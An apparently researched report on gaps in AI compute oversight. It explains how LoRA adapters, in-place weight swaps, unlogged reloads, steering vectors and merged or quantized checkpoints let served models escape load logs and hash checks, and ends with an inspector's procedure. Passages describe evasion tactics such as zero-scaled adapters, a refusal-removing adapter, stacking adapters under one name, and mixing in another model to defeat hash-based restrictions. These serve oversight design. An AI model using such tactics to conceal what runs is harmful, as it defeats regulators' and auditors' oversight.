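# Adapters, merged models and runtime weight changes as gaps in the oversight of AI compute

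## What compute oversight records and what a running model consists of

Compute oversight means regulating or checking artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for focusing on chips: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, states can restrict who buys advanced processors, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for a model's capability. Existing rules are mostly based on the number of operations. Researchers have proposed going further by recording what particular chips were doing at particular times, and many of these proposals depend on knowing which model the chips held.

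Overseers can log each model file when an operator loads it, but the software that runs modern models can add to their weights, overwrite them or shift their internal calculations after loading, sometimes differently for every request. A log of files can therefore be accurate without showing what produced a given answer.

### Weights, checkpoints and serving engines

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. When the program receives a request, a component called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then go through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with some of the weights and passes on the results. These intermediate results, called activations, differ for every input, while the weights ordinarily stay the same from one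 request to the next. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks a token according to its generation settings, which control things like the amount of randomness, and then runs another pass for the next one.

A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights. To put a model into service, an operator uses a serving engine, such as the widely used vLLM or SGLang, to copy a checkpoint from disk into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The serving engine then keeps the weights in memory and answers requests, so a model loaded once can produce a huge number of outputs.

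Serving engines can also change the model they have loaded. They can apply an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the base model's behaviour, and can use a different one for each request. They can replace weights in memory without a restart (a runtime weight update), or add a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's activations during generation. The checkpoint itself may be a merge, made by arithmetically combining the weights of several other models.

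Hashes also matter for any record of this kind. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. Two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same file without showing it to each other. Names are less reliable for this purpose. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how a model's internal representations develop during training, used Pythia, a public family of models that researchers rely on heavily. The study required a hash for every checkpoint it used, and found that widely copied files for one version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were identical to those of a sister version with a different label. Checking file sizes, or checking that the model loaded, would have missed the error. A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't show how a model behaves or how closely it resembles another.

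### Why an overseer asks which model ran

International agreements are the most demanding case. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that developers must test frontier models for their potential to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. They argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because someone has to identify the models, data and code a party used in order to test them. States have obvious reasons to cheat, and in one attack the paper describes, an operator's code swaps in a safer model whenever a query concerns safety. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) says that work on such problems is now a research field of its own, AI verification, and proposes watching the data centre's link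 to the outside world.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the developer of such a model has extra duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU regime with the since-revoked American executive order on AI and the emerging British approach, and found that none of them imposed obligations on inference, the running of a trained model. But to enforce duties that apply to a particular model, a domestic regulator checking a deployed product must first establish that the product runs that model. Companies currently supply the compute figures themselves, and Ansari's hardware paper found no independent technical means of checking those figures in any of the three jurisdictions.

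Customers and auditors have their own reasons to ask which model is running. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, point out that clients of a cloud AI service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the response, and cannot feasibly rerun a large model themselves to check. Even when nobody is dishonest, an auditor's report may not hold for the model customers use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators test it and before customers get it.

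The protection a record needs depends on who relies on it. An auditor working with a cooperative company mainly needs protection against mistakes and undisclosed updates. A treaty partner has to assume that the government being checked controls the building, the staff and the software.

### Proposals that depend on knowing the model

The least technical proposal is a registry that the data-centre operator keeps. Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds. A low-detail registry lists each job's type (training or inference), model, project and workload size. They think an operator could probably falsify it, since nobody reruns the work, and could also make one large job look like several small ones. A more detailed registry holds training transcripts, meaning the intermediate checkpoints, data, settings and random seed needed to repeat a training run. Because this material is sensitive, Scher and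 Thiergart would keep it encrypted except inside a data centre that both sides trust.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed taking the record from the chip itself, now usually called on-chip weight logging. The accelerator's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would interrupt work at random moments, copy the region of memory holding the weights to the operator's own storage, and hash that region. The chip would either keep the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the overseer trusts. An inspector could later read the hash and ask the operator for the weights that produced it, and no other data would match. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each hash covers only a piece of the model,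 and the inspector still needs the operator's records to connect that piece to the whole.

Shavit designed this for training runs, and the sampling rate reflects that. The worked example assumes an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, at random times following a Poisson distribution. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in *t* days is then 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). That is 95 per cent for a chip that spends 30 days on a training run, but about 0.4 per cent for a set of weights that occupies one chip for one hour. An overseer could raise the rate, but this would mean freezing the chips more often.

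Shavit acknowledges a second difficulty: different programs put weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to know where to look. Even so, he treats inference as a particularly straightforward extension, in which firmware snapshots the weights in memory and an inspector verifies them afterwards. That seems right for a server running one fixed checkpoint, but less clearly so for one holding a base model and many adapters, where a snapshot could show everything on the chip without showing which parts a particular request used.

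Baker and colleagues go further and propose hardware-signed workload certificates, which could attest that a specific model produced specific text from specific inputs. The certificates belong to one of the six largely independent layers of verification in their paper, the one that relies on the AI chips' own security features. When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and which memory locations would hold the weights. Protected system software would check the declaration against the code and data in memory, or sign a log for the overseer to check later. The chip could also keep a secure count of the certificates it had issued, to stop an operator from quietly discarding awkward ones.

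Baker and colleagues list checking the operator's declaration as an open problem, because an operator may disguise which data are serving as the weights. A limited open-source version of workload certificates already exists, but they doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for the full scheme. Fixing that could mean replacing millions of chips.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a narrower check that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can produce signed statements about what it is running. The TEE would hash the weights and inference code during testing and again after deployment, and an outsider would compare the two hashes.

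The published feasibility ratings line up as follows. A dash means that the paper gives no separate rating for that proposal.

| Proposal | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari, hardware paper | Ansari, inference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High, under 1 year | – | – |
| On-chip weight logging | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D | – |
| Attestation of the workload in a TEE | Medium, 1–4 years | Requires R&D | Near-term |
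| Workload certificate for each output | – | – | Requires R&D |

These labels depend on many assumptions. Scher and Thiergart use "High" when they know of no major technological hurdle, and "Medium" when the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably deliver in a year. Their time estimates cover design and implementation, and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call the assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. Ansari's scale measures technical maturity. In the inference paper, "Requires R&D" means that foundational research exists but key components are missing, with roughly five to ten years still needed. The hardware paper rates Shavit's snapshots together with the proofs of training they would support, so it gives no separate rating for weight logging.

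Ansari's two ratings for TEEs apply to different things, so they don't contradict each other. The April paper covers governance-grade attestation on AI accelerators, including training jobs spread over many chips. The September paper covers inference, and there Ansari rates TEEs "near-term" because cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, although the four big providers surveyed do not offer it through their model interfaces. Ansari then considers who might attack each mechanism, including a deployer who lies about which model is running, and rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer.

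### The load-event log

Registries, weight logs and certificates differ in who writes the record and how hard it is to forge. What they have in common is an entry that ties a model to some chips at some time. The simplest form of this is a load-event log, in which the operator's software writes a record each time it loads a model file onto accelerators. It is a simplified design that stands for a family of proposals, and no published specification lies behind it. An invented entry might look like this:

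```
time:       2026-11-30 08:14:07 UTC
machine:    node-0417, accelerators 0-7
event:      load
model:      example-70b-instruct
file hash:  sha256:9f2c...e41b
```

The last line gives the name of a common hash function, SHA-256, followed by a shortened hash.

Existing systems already come close to recording exactly which weights a running model uses. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, includes a launch procedure that writes a "deployment manifest" whenever a model goes into service. The manifest gives an identifier for the deployment, references to the weights and the training run, the model's path and served name, and the address at which it answers requests. The fields the paper lists do not include a hash of the weights. Adding one is practical, since *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning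 Models* (2025) presents a model loader that computes a hash on an Intel graphics processor as part of loading. Attaching the manifest to an evaluation is optional. Without it, the evaluation runs normally, but nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights.

An operator could falsify such a log or omit entries, and much of the work on secure hardware aims to prevent that. But even if every entry is accurate and none is missing, the sample entry establishes only that certain bytes went into the memory of eight accelerators at 08:14, not that those bytes alone determined an answer the server gave at 11:30.

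### The effective model

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, give a compact way to write down what determines an output. They built a service that runs a public base model with a private adapter inside a TEE, and define the computation that the service must perform as

y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ)

The symbols stand for the following:

- **y** is the output, and **x** is the user's input.
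- **W₀** is the set of base weights, the main body of numbers that a checkpoint supplies.
- **ΔW** is the change that the adapter makes to those weights. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change as two thin matrices, B and A, and ΔW = (α/r)BA. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α scales the strength of the change. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix they modify.
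- **θ** covers tokenization, numerical precision and the settings for choosing each token.

Li and colleagues study a fixed service with a single adapter, so W₀, ΔW and θ do not change. For a general-purpose serving engine, ΔW has to include any difference between the weights in use and the base checkpoint, whether from an adapter or a runtime update, and it may vary from one request to the next. Steering vectors act on activations without changing the weights, so they belong with θ. The effective model is everything inside the brackets except x: base weights, adapters and their scaling, in-memory changes, steering vectors, number format, tokenizer and generation settings.

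Each of these parts can affect what the running model computes. Li and colleagues note that different tokenizers can turn the same text into different tokens, and that an adapter sits in a different computational context on a different base model. If the scaling factor α is zero, the adapter contributes nothing, so an operator can load the approved adapter file, with the correct hash, and users will still get the unmodified base model. Li and colleagues therefore treat a file's identity, its actual use by the software and its effect on the computation as separate things to verify.

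The sample log entry records W₀ as of 08:14 but not ΔW or θ. Suppose the server receives two requests at 11:30 and answers one with the base model alone and the other with the base model plus an adapter trained to remove its refusals. Both answers trace back to the same entry, which is accurate in both cases. With a merged model, the hash identifies the merged file exactly, but an overseer who has never examined that file learns nothing from the hash about the models that were merged.

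A true log entry fails to identify the model behind an output when ΔW or θ can change without a new entry, or when the hash for W₀ matches no model that the overseer knows.

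## Finding the adapters in use

A load-event log that identifies only the base checkpoint omits any adapters, and operators have a commercial reason to run many of them at once. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that pay for idle GPUs because none of their custom models gets enough traffic to keep a dedicated server busy. It proposes loading one frozen set of base weights and sharing it among several custom models, each implemented as a LoRA adapter.

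### The arithmetic of one adapter

Adding the LoRA change to a single weight matrix W gives

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank of 16 used earlier, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072 to the matrix's 16,777,216, or 0.78 per cent. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 256 KiB and the matrix 32 MiB.

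The product BA has the same shape as W, so this small file can change all 16.8 million numbers in W. The rank only limits how varied the changes can be, because each row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A.

A complete adapter repeats the pattern across many matrices. The adapter Li and colleagues tested covers seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, so it has 28 × 7 × 2 = 392 A and B matrices. Its rank is 16 and its α is 32, so the engine multiplies each BA by 32/16 = 2 before adding it.

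### One base model, many adapters

A serving engine doesn't have to build W′ at all. If h is the list of activations for one token, the engine can calculate

W′h = Wh + (α/r)B(Ah)

and keep the two parts separate. It multiplies h by W as usual. On the other path it multiplies h by A, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, then by B, which expands them to 4,096 again. It scales that result and adds it to Wh.

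Engines process requests in groups called batches. Every request in a batch needs the multiplication by W, so the engine does it for all of them together, then applies each request's own A and B. One batch can mix requests for a database-query adapter, a customer-support adapter and the unmodified base model. SGLang's *LoRA Serving* gives a default limit of eight adapters per batch. At rank 16, eight adapters add only 6.25 per cent to the memory used by the example matrix.

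SGLang takes techniques for this from two research systems, Punica and S-LoRA. Li and colleagues describe Punica as running the small multiplications for different adapters together on the GPU, and S-LoRA as managing memory jointly for adapters of different ranks and the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed.

With separate paths, the base weights in memory never change. A snapshot of the kind Shavit proposed would give the same hash for them all day, however many adapters the server applied. (Another system, dLoRA, can also fold an adapter into the base weights and take it out again, so the inspector has to find out which method an engine uses.)

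vLLM keeps adapters in numbered slots in GPU memory. When it activates one, it copies the A and B matrices into a free slot and notes which adapter the slot holds. For each batch, a separate mapping tells the GPU which slot to use for which tokens. That mapping decides which adapter affects an answer, and the function that sets it writes no log line.

### How an adapter reaches a vLLM server

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the engine's own guide, describes five ways for an adapter to come into use. The source code adds another, reloading after eviction from memory. The last column of the table gives what the server writes at its ordinary logging level.

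| Route | Triggering event | What identifies the adapter | Log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup flag | The operator starts the server with `--lora-modules` | Name and path | Name and path |
| Load endpoint | Someone sends a request to `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Name and path | Name and path |
| Resolver | A user's request names an adapter that the server has not loaded | Name, which the resolver turns into a location | Name and type of resolver |
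| Default for audio or images | A prompt contains audio or an image | A mapping that the operator supplies at startup | None documented for the choice |
| In-place replacement | Someone sends a load request with `load_inplace` switched on | The old name and ID, with a path | Name and path, worded as for a first load |
| Reload after eviction | A user's request names an adapter that the engine has dropped from memory | The stored name, ID and path | None |

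Filled in with invented names, the two kinds of line in vLLM's server code look like this:

```
Loaded new LoRA adapter: name 'sql-lora', path '/adapters/sql'
Resolved and loaded LoRA adapter 'sql-lora' using FilesystemResolver
```

Neither has a hash. The path can be a folder or the name of a repository on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and the owner of either can change its contents.

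**Startup and the load endpoint.** The launch command lists every adapter only if none can be added later. Adding adapters later requires the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. vLLM warns that this setting carries security risks and shouldn't be used in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. But AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading*, a guide to software that manages vLLM servers across a cluster, requires the setting and recommends its method for production, so an inspector should expect to find the setting enabled in commercial systems.

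A **resolver** is a plug-in that looks for an adapter when a request first names it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes how the built-in file resolver works. If a request asks for `my_sql_adapter`, the resolver looks for a folder of that name in a configured directory, checks the adapter's configuration file, and loads the adapter. The engine then answers the request and keeps the adapter for later ones. Anyone who can write to that directory can therefore add a model to the server without calling the load endpoint, because an ordinary user's request is enough to load it.

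Another built-in resolver downloads adapters from a list of approved Hugging Face repositories. Its vLLM code passes the repository's name to the download function but doesn't specify a revision (a saved version of the repository). Two servers that resolve the same name on different days can therefore get different weights, even though their log lines will match.

**Defaults for audio and images.** Some models that accept speech or pictures come with an adapter that should always be active for that kind of input. vLLM lets the operator register such adapters so that users don't have to name them. In the documentation's example, the base model and its audio adapter share one name, `ibm-granite/granite-speech-3.3-2b`. A text prompt runs on the base model, while a prompt with a recording runs on the base plus the adapter. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so if a prompt contains two kinds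 of input and each has its own registered adapter, it applies neither. A record of model names would not show these differences, so the inspector also needs to know what kinds of input each prompt contained.

**In-place replacement.** vLLM normally rejects a second adapter loaded under a name already in use, but with `load_inplace` switched on, it replaces the old weights. The documentation gives the common use as asynchronous reinforcement learning, where training keeps producing new versions of an adapter and the server swaps them in without interrupting inference. An answer being generated during a swap may therefore contain tokens from both versions.

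vLLM's server code gives the replacement the old adapter's ID and writes the same "Loaded new" line as before. If the new files are at the old path, the two lines differ only in their timestamps. The server also stores the `load_inplace` setting with the adapter's entry, and the vLLM worker code rereads the files whenever a request carries that setting. Unless code elsewhere clears it, later edits to the files would take effect without another call to the endpoint. An inspector can test this on a spare server.

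**Reloading after eviction.** vLLM holds a limited number of adapters in ordinary memory and the same number or fewer in GPU slots. When ordinary memory is full, it drops the least recently used adapter. The next request for that adapter makes the vLLM worker read the files again from the stored path. If someone has edited the files since the last read, the effective model changes but the adapter's name, ID and path stay the same. No one has to call an endpoint, and vLLM reports the reload only in debug-level messages.

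### What the adapter's ID means

Each vLLM adapter has an integer ID, which an inspector could mistake for a fingerprint of its contents. The sample resolver in vLLM's current guide, which fetches adapters from Amazon's S3 storage, calculates the ID as `abs(hash(lora_name))`. Python's `hash` function is designed for quick lookups rather than cryptography, and its only input here is the adapter's name, so replacing the weights leaves the ID unchanged. Restarting the server can also change the ID even if the weights are the same, because Python deliberately varies the function between processes, according to the documentation of vLLM's Omni extension. The extension uses a stable ID instead, but derives it from the adapter's path rather than its weights.

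The vLLM server then overwrites the sample resolver's ID with a number from a simple counter. The new ID shows only the order in which the server encountered the adapters.

Programs that use vLLM as a library, without its server, choose each adapter's ID themselves. According to the vLLM code, each ID must be globally unique, but the engine doesn't enforce this. The worker looks adapters up by ID, so if a program gives two adapters the same ID, the worker finds the first one already in memory, skips loading the second, and uses the first adapter's weights for a request that names the second. vLLM also treats two adapter requests as equal if their names match, even if their paths differ.

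### How SGLang and NVIDIA Dynamo compare

SGLang also loads adapters at startup or through an endpoint. In its own interface, the `lora_path` field selects the adapter for each input, so one call can send the same question to both an adapter and the base model. Despite the field's name, the documentation's examples fill it with adapter names such as `lora0`. In the interface modelled on OpenAI's, users specify the adapter in the model field instead, as `base-model:adapter-name`.

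Adapter names are weak evidence in SGLang too. In one example from its documentation, `lora0` begins as a rank-4 adapter. The example then unloads it, loads a rank-256 adapter for database queries under the same name, and sends the same request again. The replacement does require separate unload and load calls, so a log of endpoint calls would contain both.

NVIDIA's Dynamo runs above the engine and coordinates many workers, the processes that hold the model. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, an operator sends an adapter's name and source address to the `/v1/loras` endpoint, and Dynamo downloads the files into a local cache. Dynamo supports this fully with vLLM and experimentally with SGLang. The source address is useful evidence, but the files at an address such as `s3://my-loras/customer-support-v1` can change. An earlier edition of *LoRA Adapters* shows a listing that pairs each name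 with a large number, such as 1207343256, which is again an ID with no stated connection to the weights.

Operators can reduce the confusion by giving every version its own name. The rollout guide for Gateway API Inference Extension, a Kubernetes tool for directing requests to models, describes moving traffic from `food-review-v1` to `food-review-v2` and then listing the old version for removal. This leaves a readable history as long as the operator never reuses a name.

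### Available, loaded and applied

An adapter is available if the server could obtain it, for instance from a resolver's directory, and loaded once the engine has read it into memory. The engine applies the adapter to a request by adding the adapter's BA terms to the calculation for that request's tokens. A log of one of these facts is poor evidence for the others.

vLLM's `/v1/models` endpoint, which lists the models a server offers, doesn't correspond exactly to any of them. The vLLM code leaves out adapters that a resolver could fetch but hasn't yet fetched. It continues to list an adapter after the engine has dropped it from memory, until someone formally unloads it.

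In a cluster, a log entry can also point to the wrong machine. AIBrix records a timestamp for each stage of placing an adapter, including "Scheduled" when it has chosen a machine and "Loading" while it transfers the files. It tries up to five times on the chosen machine and then picks another. Its sample events show an adapter scheduled on `pod-1`, a failure there, and a successful load on `pod-2`, so anyone who reads only the first event will look for the adapter on the wrong machine.

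An adapter can load successfully and still not affect any output. Developers of verl, a framework for training models by reinforcement learning, found this fault in its connection to SGLang. SGLang applies an adapter only when a request includes `lora_path`, and verl's requests left the field out. Training runs could therefore collect outputs from a model without the adapter they were training, and no error would appear. NVIDIA's earlier guide also has a troubleshooting entry for cases where the base model answers when the user expected the adapter. It recommends checking the model field and whether the worker that handled the request had the adapter. Some systems split each request between one worker that reads the prompt and another that generates the answer, and both need the adapter.

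A single request can mix computations from the base model and an adapter by design. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) extends vLLM to support activated LoRA, a variant in which the model can switch between adapters during inference. An adapter can reuse key-value cache entries that the base model produced, which avoids recomputing them. The answer then depends on both, and a record with one adapter name per request does not show when the adapter became active.

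### Scaling, partial use and combinations

An adapter's effect depends on more than its weights file. Anyscale, whose Ray Serve software also loads adapters from cloud storage, requires two files for each adapter. `adapter_model.safetensors` holds the weights, and `adapter_config.json` gives the rank, the scaling and the parts of the model to modify. In vLLM's sample configuration, the rank `r` is 16 and `lora_alpha` is 32, so the scale is 32/16, or 2. Changing `lora_alpha` to 16 halves the adapter's contribution but leaves the hash of the weights file unchanged, so a useful hash has to cover both files.

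Server settings also affect which adapter weights are applied. vLLM's `--lora-target-modules` option restricts adapters to chosen parts of the model, such as one matrix in each attention block. Two servers with identical adapter files but different values for this option effectively run different models. When an adapter has no weights for some part of the model, or none whose labels match, the vLLM code skips that part and logs this only in a debugging message.

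For models made of many specialised sub-networks, known as mixture-of-experts models, vLLM can also accept adapters in two file layouts, relying on the caller to declare the right one. If the caller declares the wrong one, the weights go in the wrong places and the model produces garbage output, even though the adapter's hash is correct and no error appears at load time.

Applying several adapters to the same request would give

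W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …

where each s is that adapter's own scale. An engine that allowed this would need to record every adapter and every scale. vLLM permits one adapter per prompt, and SGLang's interface takes one name per input. But this limit doesn't prevent combinations. An operator can put s₁B₁ and s₂B₂ side by side to make one wide B, and stack A₁ on A₂ to make one tall A. The product is exactly s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂. Two rank-16 adapters become a single rank-32 adapter (with α also set to 32, so that the scale is 1), and the engine's log will contain one name. Whether a combination is safe when its parts are safe is a separate matter that needs its own tests.

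### An inspection procedure

The steps below suit an inspector with access to a running vLLM server and a cooperative operator. A dishonest operator could falsify most of the evidence gathered this way.

1. **Read the launch settings from the running process.** The relevant options are `--enable-lora`, `--lora-modules`, `--default-mm-loras`, `--lora-target-modules`, and the limits on adapters in GPU and ordinary memory. Check whether `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` is on and which directories or repositories the resolvers use. A missing `VLLM_PLUGINS` variable doesn't mean that plug-ins are off, since vLLM then loads all the available ones, although the Hugging Face resolver needs an explicit entry. On SGLang, `--lora-paths` switches adapter support on by itself.

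2. **Identify the code as well as its version number.** Custom resolvers can fetch adapters from anywhere. Other software can also replace parts of the engine after it starts: verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.vllm_omni.utils* contains a function, openly labelled a hijack, that substitutes its own adapter loader for the engine's. A standard version number would not reveal the change.

3. **Query every machine.** Save the output of `/v1/models`, which gives each adapter's path and parent model, and of `/v1/loras` on Dynamo. Collect the web server's record of calls to the load and unload endpoints. On an AIBrix cluster, add the controller's events and logs, and compare the machine that reported a successful load with the machines that answered requests.

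4. **Hash the adapter files wherever they are stored.** This includes resolver directories, the Hugging Face cache and Dynamo's cache, which is at `~/.cache/dynamo_loras` by default. Hash the configuration along with the weights. These hashes describe the files at the time of inspection. Li and colleagues show that even a check immediately before loading can fail if someone swaps the file before the engine opens it. Their loader avoids this by passing the same bytes that it checked directly to the inference software; a folder that nobody can alter also works.

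5. **Examine the key-value cache.** NVIDIA's request router uses the adapter's name to keep one adapter's cached results apart from another's. If an operator replaces the weights and retains the name, old and new results look alike to the router. Ask whether the system clears the cache at each replacement, because otherwise an answer could build on intermediate results from the previous version.

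6. **Trace a sample of requests.** For each one, obtain the model field or `lora_path`, the types of input in the prompt, the time, and every worker involved. Match these to the load history of the same workers. Running a prompt with the adapter on and off can expose an adapter that does nothing, although proving that it was active for a past output takes stronger evidence.

Several mismatches suggest the record is incomplete. The most obvious is a request for an adapter that has no earlier load line on that machine. If a server lists adapters but its log has no load lines, the operator may have set the logging level too high to record them, since vLLM writes these lines as routine information. SGLang's examples start the server with logging set to warnings only.

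Two load lines for the same adapter name, with no removal or restart between them, indicate that the adapter was replaced in place. An adapter may have been reloaded without a log entry if its files were modified after its last load line. Unlogged reloads are also possible if a server has answered requests for more adapters than fit in its ordinary memory, because it must have dropped some and may have read them again.

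Gaps in the ID numbers are weaker evidence, because vLLM's counter also advances when a user requests an adapter that doesn't exist. A missing number may just result from a mistyped request.

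## Identifying merged checkpoints and their sources

An operator who serves one adapter to every user has little reason to keep it separate from the base model. In a single test reported in *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeping the adapter separate slowed prompt processing by 5.6 per cent and token generation by 24 per cent. Adding the adapter to the base weights once and saving the result avoids this slowdown and produces an ordinary checkpoint that any serving engine can load. Operators can also merge several complete models. In either case, the new file need not include any record of the models used to make it.

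### How merging works

To fold an adapter into its base, the operator adds (α/r)BA to each matrix that the adapter covers and stores only the sum.

The simplest way to merge complete models is to take a weighted average of their weights. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) gives the formula as θ_merged = Σ wᵢθᵢ, where each θᵢ is the weights of one parent model and the numbers wᵢ add up to one. The parents normally share an architecture and a common starting point.

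Task arithmetic works with differences instead. The operator subtracts the base W₀ from each fine-tuned model Wᵢ, scales each difference by a number λᵢ, and adds them all to the base:

W_merged = W₀ + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − W₀)

Two parent models may have changed the same weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel when merged. The TIES method deals with this by discarding each parent's smallest changes, choosing the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averaging only the changes in that direction.

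The table applies these methods to a two-by-two matrix. P and Q are two models fine-tuned from the same base.

| Matrix | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Parent P | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Parent Q | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Equal average | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 3.1 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
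| TIES, keeping half the changes | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

TIES keeps P's two largest changes, +0.4 (top left) and +0.6 (bottom right), and Q's, +0.6 (top right) and −0.4 (bottom right). The parents' changes have opposite signs only at the bottom right, where P's is larger, so TIES drops Q's. Task arithmetic with both λs at 0.5 would give exactly the equal average.

The merging method can affect the merged model as much as the choice of parents. In *Audit Before You Merge*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged the same four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways. The unmerged model solved 70.7 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Adding all four adapters at full strength reduced this to 60.3 per cent, while adding them at half strength gave 70.5 per cent. To identify a merged model, a record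 therefore has to give the method and the scaling as well as the parents.

### What the log shows after a merge

Suppose P and Q are complete models whose hashes an overseer has on file, and an operator loads their average. With invented hashes, the records look like this:

```
on file:    model P       sha256:3b91...07fd
on file:    model Q       sha256:e4d7...b26c

event:      load
model:      assistant-v3
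file hash:  sha256:c70e...158a
```

The load entry is accurate, but SHA-256 produces hashes that look unrelated even when the inputs are nearly identical. The overseer therefore can't connect the merge to P or Q by comparing the three hashes. If the overseer had restricted P by its hash alone, an operator could avoid the restriction by mixing in one per cent of Q.

Operators often quantize a model's weights, which means rounding them so they can be stored in fewer bits to save memory. This changes the model's hash, as merging does, but doesn't require a second model. The quantized copy still behaves much like the original.

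Rounding can also erase much of an adapter when an operator merges it into a model. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) examined a deliberately small update to NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. In the 16-bit format BF16, a weight changes only if the update reaches about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of its size; otherwise it rounds back to its old value. Only 2.6 per cent of the weights covered by the adapter changed, and 66 per cent of the update's overall size was lost. Merging the same adapter into NVIDIA's release in 8-bit and 4-bit formats erased 93 per cent of the update's overall size and left the 4-bit weights unchanged.

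Larger updates are better preserved, but the loss can still make a model much less accurate. In one test by Li, Wang and colleagues, a simple merge into a 4-bit Llama model reduced its accuracy at classifying banking questions from 93.0 to 55.6 per cent. Even when "base plus adapter" accurately describes how someone made a file, it can therefore be a poor guide to how the file behaves.

Evaluations of a separate adapter do not automatically apply to the merged model. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 trained models on 3,406 prompts. The two versions of each model gave the same answer on 92.4 to 99.1 per cent of prompts. Only three pairs met a test for equivalence set in advance, which required 99 per cent agreement and closely matching headline results. *Sol-H3* (2026) found a more visible difference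 in a video model, where merging changed the generated scene and introduced grid-like patterns.

Given these losses, it would be better for an operator to hash each tensor, or block of numbers, in a checkpoint separately. In the Nemotron example, the unchanged 4-bit tensors would still match NVIDIA's release, which would point to the source straight away. Scale-QLoRA's own merging method leaves even more to match because it changes only the scale factors shared by small blocks of weights. The 4-bit codes, about 90 per cent of the file, stay identical to the base. Hashing by tensor doesn't help with models merged by ordinary averaging, which changes almost every tensor.

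### Why compute records miss merges

Merging requires no training data or training run. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, roughly 400 trillion times more. Merging also works for very large models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes building DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera from weighted sums of its parents' tensors, with work that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

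*Empower Vision Applications with LoRA LMM* (2024) presents VaLoRA, a serving system that merges an adapter into a 7-billion-parameter model, or removes it, in under 10 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100. An earlier system, dLoRA, took 53 milliseconds. These figures are for weights already in accelerator memory. Saving a merged checkpoint takes longer because the machine must read and write whole files, but ordinary processors can do that work, so it need not appear in accelerator records.

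Random memory snapshots are unlikely to catch the merge in progress. At the rate in Shavit's worked example, the chance of a snapshot during a ten-second merge on one chip is about 1 in 86,400. A later snapshot could capture the merged weights while the server is using them, but its hash would be as uninformative as the one in the log.

Compute records are still useful for the parents, because a merge can only combine what earlier training produced. According to *Darwin Family* (2026), simple averaging and task arithmetic work well when the parents are closely aligned in function and training history. The parents of a useful merge are therefore likely to be related models, and some of their training runs may already be on record. But the overseer lacks the link from those runs to the merged file.

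### Merging inside a running server

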